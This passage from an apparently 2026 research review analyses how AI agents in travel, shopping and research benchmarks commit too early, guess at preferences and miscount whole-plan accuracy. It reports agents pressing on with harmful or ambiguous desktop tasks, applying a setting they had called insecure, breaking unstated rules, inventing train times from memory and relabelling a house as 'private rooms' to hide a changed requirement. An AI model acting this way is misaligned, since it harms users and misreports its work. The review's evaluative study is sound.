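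The team also tested the gate and rollback separately, again with GPT-4o. The gate alone lowered the share of overturned commitments from 31.7% to 14.5%. Rollback alone left it at 31.2%, as expected, because the measure counts an overturned commitment even if the system repairs the damage. Recall on DRBench is a fairer test of rollback. Rollback alone raised recall from 16.2% to 17.8%, the gate alone raised it to 19.0%, and both together raised it to 19.6%, so most of the benefit came from preventing bad commitments. The complete system added an average of 4.8 model calls per task and took 14% longer.

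### What the headline reduction counts

The paper's headline claim is that DeepRewind reduces premature commitments by 59.1%. That figure matches the three GPT-4o rows in the table, whose average falls from 34.0% to 13.9%. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and how much DeepRewind reduces premature commitments in newer models is less certain. The evidence that it improves reports is broader, since recall rose by an average of 3.6 points across four models, including GPT-5.4.

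The measure also counts only the contradictions that the agent finds later in the same run. If the agent never opens the railway's booking page, nothing in its record contradicts the 8:10, and the choice counts as sound. An agent that searches less can therefore look more careful. This probably didn't favor DeepRewind here, because both versions had the same search limits and a blocked commitment gives the agent a reason to keep looking. But the measure would be a poor way to compare two products with different search habits. That comparison would require checking the accepted claims against sources outside the run.

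The tasks were research questions, so a gate that improves an agent's reports may not help it choose a train. In travel planning, a single page often answers the question, and opening it may take less work than estimating the risk of skipping it.

### Accepting the first offer

A simpler way a shopping agent can commit too early is by paying before it has compared the offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, simulates a market where AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A typical customer wants a restaurant that sells a certain dish and has outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses are invented, with restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. The larger market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

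The researchers scored each purchase as

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items, and $P$ is the price paid. The fit, $F$, is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. An agent that buys a nearly suitable meal therefore loses the customer the full price.

Every model strongly favored the first offer to arrive and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference, when hiring contractors, but still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of the search results mattered much less. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in different orders, the leading models chose each position about equally often. This suggests the agents can compare options they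 see together, but often pay before the other offers arrive.

A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these percentages don't measure lost money. Another experiment comes closer because it measured the customers' total benefit. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, that benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes a poor early offer more likely, and that the agents then accept it. They didn't test these steps separately, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

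An obvious remedy is to stop the agent from paying until it has received several offers or a deadline has passed. The experiments used basic agents with no such rule, so they don't show how much it would help.

### Guessing what the traveler wants

An agent can also commit to a wrong interpretation of the request. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with travel planning. A simulated traveler, played by GPT-4o, gives the agent the basic trip details but withholds some preferences. The agent can search for flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, question the traveler, and recommend options. The traveler only hints at a preference, either when the agent asks about the right subject or after several turns without progress. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule.

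For each part of the trip, the best option scores 1, any other option that meets all the preferences scores 0.8, and anything else scores 0. When the agents could recommend only one option for each part, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33. A random pick would average about 0.18, because each list normally has one best option, three other acceptable ones and 15 unsuitable ones. GPT-4o uncovered 24% of the preferences by asking. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most, 26%, but scored slightly lower, so it seems to have made less use of what it learned.

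When the agents could recommend several options and the researchers counted only the best, GPT-4o's score more than doubled, to 0.71. Yet it learned less about the traveler, uncovering 13% of the preferences by asking, so the improvement came from covering more possibilities. A person can use a shortlist of hotels, but an agent that makes the booking has to choose one. Allowing longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many models repeated themselves or went off topic in the extra turns.

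These results come from 2025 models and a scripted traveler who drops hints on purpose. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from research agents given questions with details removed. To choose realistic omissions, the team had three junior researchers use an agent for two weeks and reword their questions until the answers satisfied them. Of 203 reworded questions, 176 added information missing from the original, mostly about scope (such as the time, place or population), technical terms or preferences for the answer. The team then made vague versions of questions from three benchmarks, ran three agents on both versions, and graded every answer against the complete question.

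Removing everything at once cut scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Removing only the scope or the technical terms also lowered scores substantially in most cases, while removing preferences usually had less effect. In one example, the complete question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

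The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them didn't change significantly, even for the vaguest questions. A check that compares each claim with its source would therefore pass many of these answers, even though they answer a different question. It would also pass a weekend plan that gives the correct fare for children under 12 when one of the children is 13.

The agents usually failed to notice that a question was missing information. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of its runs, while DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked in no more than 2%. GPT-5.4 showed no sign of recognizing that anything was missing in 55% to 74% of its runs on these questions. The questions were mostly scholarly, so the rates may differ for holidays, but an agent could similarly overlook a missing travel date.

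### Contradictory requests and unstated rules

Some requests should make an agent stop because they are contradictory, impossible or dangerously unclear. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 such tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The tasks fall into three groups of 30: instructions that become harmful in context, ambiguous instructions, and contradictory or impossible goals. In one ambiguous task, the user asks the agent to run "the script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and it deleted all the files.

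A language model judged whether each of nine agents intended to continue anyway and whether the agent did so. On average, the agents intended to continue in 80.8% of tasks and did so in 41.3%.

| Task group | Intended to press on | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |

The last group has the lowest completion rate largely because nearly half of its tasks can't be completed. The researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably provoked the behavior, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. The comparison between prompts is more informative. When the researchers told the agents to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed, Claude Opus 4's rate of intending to continue fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell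 from 84.4% to 44.4%. Most of the other models improved less.

Reflection also failed when models identified a problem but went ahead anyway. After a prompt to consider safety and context, o4-mini wrote that the file permissions the user had requested were insecure, named a safer setting, and then typed the command for the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 recognized that a 20,000-gigabyte partition wouldn't fit on a 54-gigabyte disk but tried to create it because the user had asked. In a travel product, a warning in the agent's reasoning would be little use if the booking still went through. A separate program that can stop the action might catch cases like these.

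*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when instructions leave something out, such as a rule the user never mentions. It ran newer models, including GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks such as setting folder permissions and writing reports from logs. Each task was run with full instructions and with six kinds of gap, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, agents finished 77.0% of the tasks and followed the rules in 98.7% of runs. Without the goal, they finished only 13.8%. Without the restrictions, they still finished 77.5%, but they followed the rules in only 4.7% of runs, and every run that finished the task broke a rule.

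Not all of that is the agents' fault, because nobody can reliably follow an unstated rule, and the researchers had deliberately placed forbidden tools within reach. The result still matters because a missing restriction leaves the work looking finished, whereas a missing goal tends to stop it, which alerts the user. If the parents don't mention a nut allergy, for example, the agent can book a table without difficulty, and nothing in the confirmation will look wrong.

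### When to ask, and when to assume and say so

Asking more often does not help if the questions come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by withholding a piece of information and supplying it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. They used 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks, which cover office work, software repair and online tool use. The tool-use benchmark gave the clearest results. The scores below are the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

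| When the agent learned the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early helped the agent almost as much as having it from the start, but by 70% of the way through the task, learning it no longer helped. The benefit of learning an input, such as which data source to use, declined more gradually. For the family, the goal might be whether the weekend is for the museum or for visiting relatives, and an input might be which station they leave from. The agent should ask about the goal before it searches for anything.

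The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that answers after the midpoint leave the agent worse off than never asking. The detailed results don't support this as a general rule. On the software tasks, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still gave a score of 0.71, against 0.46 without it, and on the office tasks timing made little difference. The samples are also small, with the goal results coming from 18 combinations of task and model. The scores are based on three attempts, whereas a family planning a weekend gets one.

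Unless told to ask, the models asked clarifying questions late or not at all. Each model was tested in 100 office-task sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Telling models to ask doesn't necessarily fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompts alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose separate training rewards for when to ask and for how useful the answer is.

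The alternative is to make an assumption and state it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, answers with a stated assumption lost more points than answers from runs that had noticed nothing, in three of four conditions. This doesn't show that stating the assumption did harm, because the agents chose when to state one and may have noticed the gap mainly when it was large. The grading also stopped at the first answer, so it missed the main benefit of a statement like "I have priced both children as under 12", which is that a parent can read it and correct it. Tests without a user who replies similarly miss the benefit of asking questions. Requests for clarification in *AM-Bench* got no answer, and some runs on LifeSearch, a benchmark of graded reports, stopped to ask a question.

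A rough calculation helps with the choice. Let $p$ be the chance that the assumption is wrong, $L$ the loss if the plan goes ahead on it, $s$ the chance that the user sees the stated assumption and corrects it in time, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is better when

$$c < p\,(1 - s)\,L$$

Suppose the agent estimates a 30% chance that it has the wrong children's fares, a mistake that would cost $40. If it is only writing a plan, and a parent has an 80% chance of catching the mistake, the expected loss is $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 40 = \$2.40$, and a clear note at the top of the plan may be enough. If it is about to buy non-refundable tickets, the chance of catching the mistake in time, $s$, is close to zero and the expected loss is about $12, which justifies a ten-second question. For an allergy, the loss $L$ is so large that the agent should ask even if the chance of a mistake,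 $p$, is tiny. The agent can avoid some questions by searching, so it should look up the museum's opening hours itself and ask the family only about things that only they know.

Researchers have begun to build such trade-offs into shopping agents. The instructions in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tell the agent that each question uses up some of the shopper's patience and that a refused purchase uses up twice as much. With those weights, a question that would settle the matter is worth asking only if the agent thinks a refusal is more than 50% likely. That threshold may suit a shop where the customer can say no, but it would be far too high for booking a room that the family can't cancel. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate the uncertainty of the request from 0 to 1 before every action and requires a question above a set threshold.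 A single threshold accounts for $p$ but not $L$, so it treats uncertainty about a shirt's color the same as uncertainty about an allergy. The agent also supplies the rating itself, and Wen and colleagues found that agents often don't notice what is missing.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) gives a second, cheaper model partial control over a shopping agent's decision to buy. The shopper has told the agent to complete the purchase and not to interrupt unless it must. The second model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, not that instruction. If it judges the evidence insufficient, the agent can at most ask the shopper to confirm.

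The user may not have an answer, though. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), researchers asked people to imagine shopping for a sweater, then asked them ten direct questions about features such as the neckline and shoulder style. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. A parent can give a child's age immediately but may not know whether a "family room" needs two double beds. For that question, the agent would do better to show two rooms with their prices and let the parent choose.

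## Travel and shopping benchmarks checked by rule

Travelers mainly want to know whether an itinerary will work. A program can check this if the trip is limited to a fixed list of trains, hotels and museums. It looks up each item in the plan and tests it against rules, such as whether a visit falls within opening hours, so no person or language model has to judge whether the plan seems good.

Several travel and shopping benchmarks check an agent's results by rule. Each uses a sandbox, a copy of part of the world in which timetables and prices stay the same throughout the test. These benchmarks provide the best available figures on how often an agent gets a whole trip or shopping basket right, but their conditions are tidier than those of real planning.

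### How DeepPlanning sets and grades a trip

The most detailed of these benchmarks is *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba. It has 120 travel tasks, each in both Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The team released the benchmark in January 2026, and the paper appeared in July in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

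Each travel task is to plan a trip of two to seven days in China. The agent has nine tools for searching trains, flights, hotels, restaurants, attractions and routes between places. Each task has a database of about 7,700 records. Most of the data is real and comes from travel and map services. The agent has to return a schedule timed to the minute, with itemized costs. In one sample plan, three people travel from Hefei to Nanjing, reach a museum at 8:37 on the second morning and wait 23 minutes for it to open.

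The team builds each task backward from a solution:

1. It picks a departure city, a destination and a date.
2. It adds personal requirements, such as a flight that leaves after 7:00.
3. It adds implicit constraints that the agent can discover only by searching, such as an attraction that closes that day or a flight with few tickets left.
4. It adjusts the database so that exactly one best solution exists.
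5. A language model turns the requirements into a conversational request, and human experts check it.

In the shopping tasks, the agent fills a cart with invented products and has to work out which coupons to combine. Sometimes a more expensive item unlocks a discount that lowers the total. The request often leaves out the shopper's clothing size, but the agent can look it up in their profile.

A program grades the travel plans. It first applies 21 "commonsense" checks in eight groups:

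| Group | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Route | The number of days is right; the trip ends where it began; transfers between cities connect |
| Database match | The hotels exist; the attractions exist; the restaurants exist; the transport exists |
| Daily structure | The hotel is traceable; each day ends at a hotel where needed; the plan includes essential meals; it includes essential attractions |
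| Timing | Nothing overlaps; transfers have enough time |
| Opening hours | Visits fall within opening hours; meals fall within service hours; no visit is on a closing day |
| Visit length | Time at attractions is reasonable; time for meals is reasonable |
| Cost | The total adds up |
| Variety | Meals vary; attractions vary |

The commonsense score has eight equally weighted groups of checks, and a plan earns credit for a group only if it passes every check in it. The personal score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's stated requirements and 0 otherwise. Whole-plan accuracy, which the paper calls case accuracy, counts only plans with perfect scores on both. In shopping, the cart must match the correct one exactly.

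Before grading, a language model converts the written itinerary into a structured form, so a conversion error could be mistaken for a planning error.

### Good part scores, few flawless plans

The best model in the January paper was GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting. It earned 88.5% of the commonsense points and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of its plans, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct.

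Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. Suppose a plan faces 21 checks and passes each one 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it passes them all is

$$0.97^{21} \approx 0.53$$

so nearly half the plans contain an error, even though 97% sounds reliable. For 90% of plans to be flawless, the agent would have to pass each check about 99.5% of the time.

Real errors aren't independent. One wrong train arrival time can fail three checks if the agent then plans a museum visit that overlaps with the journey, starts too soon after it and runs past closing time. Difficult trips also tend to have several errors, while easy ones have none. Both effects concentrate the errors in fewer plans, so more plans are flawless. With an average pass rate of 97% on 21 checks, the share of flawless plans could range from 37%, if no plan failed more than one check, to 97%, if every flawed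 plan failed all 21.

The table below uses scores from the March 3, 2026 version of the leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page. The fourth column multiplies the published commonsense score, raised to the eighth power, by the published personal score. It gives the highest percentage of flawless plans an agent could produce if its failures in the eight groups and on the personal requirements were independent. All figures are percentages.

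| Model | Commonsense score | All personal requirements met | Flawless plans if independent, at most | Flawless plans, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 24 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 88.5 | 83.3 | 31 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, without thinking | 83.6 | 79.9 | 19 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 79.3 | 70.9 | 11 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5, high | 78.7 | 65.9 | 10 | 18.9 |
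| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 2 | 5.9 |

("Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it acts or answers.)

Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on both parts but produced far more plans that worked. Its plans failed 1.1 of the eight groups on average, against 0.9 for GPT-5.2. But 61.5% of Claude's plans had no failures, so the rest must have failed at least 2.9 groups on average, compared with between 1.4 and 1.9 for GPT-5.2's faulty plans. Claude's plans were mostly either right or badly wrong, while GPT-5.2 more often made one or two mistakes in an otherwise good plan. Enough runs without a usable plan would produce the same pattern if the scorer gives them zero. Claude's pattern is better for the traveler, but this can't be predicted from the part scores.

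Part scores can also improve without more plans being fully correct. *Polished but Unresolved* (September 2026) tested a method meant to relieve the pressure on agents late in long tasks. On TravelPlanner, an older benchmark with similar scoring, every part score rose but the share of fully correct plans stayed the same. On DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, however, the method raised whole-cart accuracy from 19.0% to 23.0%.

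A four-point difference in scores may not mean much. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (October 2026) ran small models repeatedly on DeepPlanning's travel tasks. Scores from single runs had a typical standard deviation of 2.3 points. The researchers ignored differences below 3.5 points between averages of four runs, and the same setup drifted by up to 5 points from one night to another. This variation is far too small to explain the 26-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but it could easily explain the order of models a point or two apart.

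### The answer key can be wrong

The January paper reports Gemini 3 Flash's shopping score as 60.0% in the text but 51.7% in the main table. The model scored 61.6% on the March leaderboard, after Qwen changed several shopping tasks and corrected errors in the answer key. That is the leaderboard's highest shopping score, just above GPT-5.2's 61.4%, but the model got only 5.9% of its travel plans fully right.

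Other scores changed much more between the two versions. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking rose from 10.6% to 38.0% on shopping. The change log doesn't separate the effects of the new tasks and the corrected answers, so it is best not to rely on the January shopping scores. A program applies rules consistently, but people and language models write the rules and the answers, and human reviewers missed these mistakes in January.

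The March leaderboard is old for this field, because Claude's share of flawless travel plans rose from 22.7% to 61.5% between versions 4.5 and 4.6. The September and October results come from lower-scoring setups, so they don't show how much the leading models have improved since.

### What went wrong in 140 failed runs

Zhang and colleagues labelled 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping, to find out why plans fail.

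Some of the errors came from skipped verification. The agent scheduled two attractions in a row without looking up the travel time between them, and it skipped more of these searches as the number of attractions grew. In other cases the agent had the facts but ignored what they implied, for example by trying to book a flight for four people when only two tickets remained. The team counted 86 such violations of implicit constraints in travel and 21 in shopping.

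Failures to make the whole plan fit together were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. They include activities that overlap, days that don't connect, too many restaurants of one kind, and carts that miss the cheapest combination of items and coupons.

These are counts of errors, and one run can contain several, since the 80 travel runs had 101 global failures. The counts therefore don't show what share of plans failed, or which error came first. If the agent never looks up the journey between two museums and then schedules visits that can't both happen, the missing search caused the inconsistency, and a check at the search stage would have prevented both errors.

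The labels also include copying errors, which don't fit any of this report's three types. Sometimes the agent found the right fact but copied it wrongly, such as by listing a 100-yuan price as 150. A program that compares the finished plan with the search results would help with these errors, but telling the agent to search more wouldn't.

### Whether more searching helps

In the January paper, models that made more tool calls generally produced better travel plans. GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per task and came first. The extra calls probably helped, because a long trip has many facts to look up, but stronger models may also be better at both searching and planning.

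Within one model, though, better plans can come with fewer tool calls. When Claude Opus 4.5 used thinking, its tool calls fell from 79.5 to 72.9 per task, while its share of flawless plans rose from 6.7% to 22.7%. It seems to have chosen its searches better or used the results better. Thinking doesn't always help, since Qwen3.5-Plus did about equally well with and without it in March.

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) uses a more direct test, giving the agent all the facts and checking whether its plans improve. The benchmark, built mainly at ByteDance, has 150 trips in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. The trips are hard to plan because they include fixed appointments, such as timed museum tickets and restaurant reservations. The team closed off time slots until many of the tasks had only one workable schedule.

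The main rule connects each activity to the next:

$$s_j \ge f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the time at which activity $i$ finishes, $\tau_{ij}$ is the travel time to activity $j$, $\delta_j$ is how early the traveler must arrive, and $s_j$ is when activity $j$ starts. If the family's train arrives at 10:10, the museum is 20 minutes away, and visitors must arrive 15 minutes early, the earliest slot they can make is 10:45. The 11:00 ticket works, but with only 15 minutes to spare.

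To test the agents with all the facts supplied, the researchers took the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments and put every opening window, available slot, travel time and minimum visit length into the instructions. GPT-5.2 produced a workable schedule for 11 of the 30 tasks, the same number as when it had to look things up. Gemini 3 Pro solved one more task than before, and Doubao-1.8-Pro solved three fewer. Requiring the agents to open every booking page would therefore have barely helped on these trips, because the agents failed at fitting the facts together.

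That result comes from the ordinary version of the test, in which the search tools return neat text. When they returned pictures of web pages instead, GPT-5.2's share of workable schedules over all 150 tasks fell from 32.67% to 19.33%. Finding the facts becomes a problem again when the agent has to read them from an image, such as by recognizing that a gray time slot has sold out.

### The decline near ten constraints

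*WorldTravel* also gives the clearest picture of what happens as conditions pile up. The figures are averages over ten models from 2025, using text.

| Hard constraints in the task | Workable schedules |
|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% |

Success falls faster than it would if the constraints were independent. In that case, a 36.3% success rate with six or seven constraints would mean meeting each one about 86% of the time. At that rate, about 19% of schedules with ten or eleven constraints should still work, but only 3.4% did. A likely reason is that fixed times restrict each other. For example, a 10:30 museum ticket pushes lunch past noon, which shortens the afternoon. Tasks with more constraints may also be harder in other ways, since they weren't made by adding constraints one at a time to the same trip.

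The capacity limit of ten constraints reported in *WorldTravel* is better read as specific to the models tested. GPT-5.2 scored above 40% with up to nine constraints and 13.5% with ten or eleven, while GLM-4.6 fell to zero. In DeepPlanning, scores also declined, but more gently, as trips got longer. A program should therefore check times and transfers on crowded days, even if the agent handles simple days well.

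Five people with graduate-level education also made mistakes on a sample of 30 tasks. They produced workable schedules 77.86% of the time and broke 6.5% of the hard constraints on average. GPT-5.2 broke 21.9% of the hard constraints.

### Details from memory

The search tools in both of these benchmarks return accurate information. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) makes the search problem harder. Its sandbox contains 8,210 documents from travel sites and forums about 15 cities in China and the United States. The team removed advertising but deliberately kept outdated opinions, conflicting reviews and factual errors. Each of the 228 requests includes a photo, often cropped, of a place the agent has to identify.

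The team also built a database of facts from the same documents and hid it from the agents. A program checks every detail in the plan, including flight numbers, departure times and hotel names, against this database. On the complex requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 68.6% of its details correct. The models from other companies got between 45% and 53%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

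Many of the wrong details were train or flight numbers and departure or arrival times. Xu and colleagues found that a recurring cause was that agents often filled in a detail from memory when a first search failed, instead of searching again. In this report's terms, the agent replaces a check with an unchecked assumption. A program could catch such details by rejecting any time or number that doesn't appear in the documents the agent opened.

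The agents were less accurate on simple requests than on complex ones. For example, o4-mini averaged 12 tool calls on simple requests and got 40.2% of the details right, compared with 19 calls and 49.0% on complex requests. Xu and colleagues conclude that active searching makes agents invent fewer details. Comparisons between models support this conclusion less well. On complex requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 8 calls and got 65.9% right, while Qwen3-VL made 29 and got 45.6%.

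They also report that agents are less able to meet preferences, such as the type of food or hotel, when requests are complex. The share of o3's plans that met them fell from 55.4% to 27.6%, which they attribute to the extra load of checking facts. The drop may partly reflect the number of preferences, which is one to four in simple requests and two to eight in complex ones. If the number roughly doubles and each preference is as hard to meet as before, the share would fall from 55.4% to $0.554^2$, or about 31%, without any extra load.

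To measure the effect of bad sources, the team replaced the misleading documents about attractions with neutral ones. GPT-4o-mini delivered a usable plan for 49.1% of requests with the misleading documents and 57.7% with the neutral ones. Its share of correct details hardly changed (47.3% versus 48.9%).

The sample code for the budget check in the VeriTrip paper accepts a plan that costs up to 1.5 times the limit, which is looser than a traveler would expect. With the family's $700 weekend budget, a plan that costs $1,050 would pass.

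### A plan that needed a different city

TravelPlanner (2024) established this style of testing, though its scores are now mostly of historical interest. It has 1,000 test requests for trips in the United States, and a plan succeeds only if it satisfies eight commonsense rules and every stated condition on budget, rooms, food and transport. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (March 2026), Wu, Sun and colleagues measured a success rate of 11.8% for Kimi-K2.5, a very large general model. They also trained a much smaller model on similar tasks, with the benchmark's own checks as the reward, and it reached 62.8%.

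During the reward stage of that training, the small model's average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions fell from 41.9% to 36.7%. A model can therefore score high on TravelPlanner because it has practiced for it, without being a better researcher in general.

The rules are also too coarse to catch some bad schedules. One plan that passed every rule is a three-day trip from St. Petersburg to Appleton, Wisconsin. The outbound flight leaves at 22:51 on the first day and lands at 00:42, but the plan lists it under "Morning/Afternoon" and has the traveler check in that evening. The flight home leaves at 7:19 on the third day, so the traveler would pay $874 in airfare for a single day in Appleton.

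Wu and colleagues show a failed run almost in full, and it is the most useful thing they published for this subject. In it, the agent must plan a trip for two people in Milwaukee who want five days in two Michigan cities for $1,700. They want private rooms in places that allow parties, and they don't want to fly.

The agent retrieves a list of 12 cities. It chooses Detroit because it is a major city, adds Grand Rapids, and works out the driving route before looking for somewhere to stay. Detroit has a suitable private room for $69 a night. Grand Rapids has six listings, but none is a private room that allows both parties and a stay this short. One private room bans parties and has a three-night minimum, and another bans visitors and has a four-night minimum.

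The agent doesn't go back to the ten other cities still on the list. It searches for attractions and restaurants in Grand Rapids, adds an entire house at $483 a night to the plan, and describes it as "private rooms/private areas". The scorer fails the plan because an entire house isn't the room type the travelers requested.

This is premature commitment, as with the family's 8:10 train. The agent chose the cities before it knew whether they had rooms, and when it learned that one didn't, it changed the requirement. The summary's wording hides this change, so a traveler who reads only the summary wouldn't know there was a decision to make.

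The agents could recover from smaller setbacks. In the Appleton run, the agent found no driving route and switched to flights, which only required a different next step. In the Michigan run, the agent would have had to give up a choice its route already depended on, then redo the work. Wu and colleagues call the failure to do this a lack of global backtracking. Their agents were small models, so we can't tell from this run how often a leading model fails the same way, but Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from Claude Opus 4.5's failures.

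A rule check on the finished plan would catch the wrong room type, but it wouldn't show that the agent needed to change the city. Twelve cities make 66 possible pairs, and a program can check them all quickly if it has the room data for every city. ATLAS, HiMAP-Travel and planners that pass the constraints to a solver take different approaches to such problems, and a later section covers how well they work.

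### What the sandbox leaves out

A real room can sell out or change price between the search and the payment. This doesn't happen in a sandbox, so Xu and colleagues warn that their results don't extend to live booking. Testing in a sandbox also affects which checks look useful. Reading the price again just before paying may be one of the best protections a booking agent can have, but it would appear useless in a frozen database, where the price never changes.

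Of these benchmarks, only VeriTrip rewards an agent for doubting a source. DeepPlanning instructs the agent to "completely trust the query results", so comparing a hotel's own page with a booking site's would only use up tool calls. TravelPlanner's data also includes lodgings that seem to be listed in the wrong city, such as a "Brooklyn home" in Grand Rapids and one in Appleton described as two minutes from the subway.

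DeepPlanning's travel tasks have no user for the agent to consult. The instructions say the request is complete and forbid the agent to ask questions or seek confirmation. This keeps the grading fair, but it rules out the simplest solution to the Michigan problem, which is to tell the travelers that Grand Rapids has no suitable room and offer them the house or another city. Some travelers would have been glad to have the house, but others would have objected to paying seven times the Detroit price.

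None of these benchmarks measures how much harm a plan's errors would do to the user. Whole-plan accuracy treats every failure alike, so a DeepPlanning itinerary fails whether the error is a missed train or a second dinner at the same kind of restaurant. Two agents with the same score could therefore do very different amounts of harm.

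## Research reports graded against rubrics

Outside a sandbox, a program has no fixed list of trains and hotels to check a plan against, and a report can usually take more than one acceptable form. Researchers therefore grade reports with a rubric, a list of requirements that each report either meets or misses. FINDER's checklists are rubrics of this kind, and newer rubrics cover questions closer to those ordinary people ask.

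### How LifeSearch turns a report into a score

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tencent, tested 12 agents on 203 tasks, 102 in Chinese and 101 in English. Crowd workers wrote the original requests, a language model filtered out the unclear ones, and experts expanded the rest into research tasks. The experts then wrote 4,014 rubric items, about 20 per task, and gave each a weight from 0 to 1. About 40% of the items name a specific number, event or document.

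In one task, someone filling in university applications wants to compare tuition and admission test scores at the University of Oregon and UCF. The report should use official data first and two commercial sites only as a backup. One rubric item requires the report to calculate the midpoint of the published test score range instead of quoting a median, and another requires a table with one row per school.

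A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the report and passes or fails it on each item. It doesn't search the web, because the experts have already checked the facts and written them into the items. The score for a task is the weighted share of items passed:

$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r y_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here $w_r$ is the weight of item $r$, and $y_r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An agent's overall score is the average of its task scores. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 63.4% and Claude Opus 5 second with 56.1%, while the other ten agents scored below 50%. The tests ran in August 2026, so they don't include models released since. The table shows the scores, in percent, of the top two agents and the one that came last.

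| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini-3.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 58.3 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Company and competitor research | 62.9 | 52.4 | 32.8 |
| Academic and professional literature | 67.8 | 60.7 | 36.0 |
| Financial market analysis | 60.7 | 55.7 | 33.2 |
| Policy and government data | 65.6 | 58.2 | 35.1 |
| Industry news and trends | 59.5 | 52.6 | 36.5 |
| Technical tools and developer resources | 65.6 | 59.7 | 32.7 |
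| All tasks | 63.4 | 56.1 | 34.7 |

Only the first domain is mainly about everyday life. It has just nine tasks, and its definition covers things like history, biographies and sports records. The other six mostly concern work, although someone investing their savings might ask a financial question. No domain is devoted to travel or shopping. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest on everyday facts, but eight of the 12 agents scored higher there than overall, so the results don't show that everyday questions are especially hard.

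The averages also hide a lot of variation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks.

### Failures that the instructions had ruled out

Wang, Jin and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of failure but don't count how often each occurred. Some agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped to ask the user a question. There was no user to answer, so a run could end without a report. Others, most noticeably Hy4 Preview, used evidence from the wrong period, such as current data when the task specified an earlier date. Agents also wrote fluent reports that covered the topic but omitted a required name, figure, date or source.

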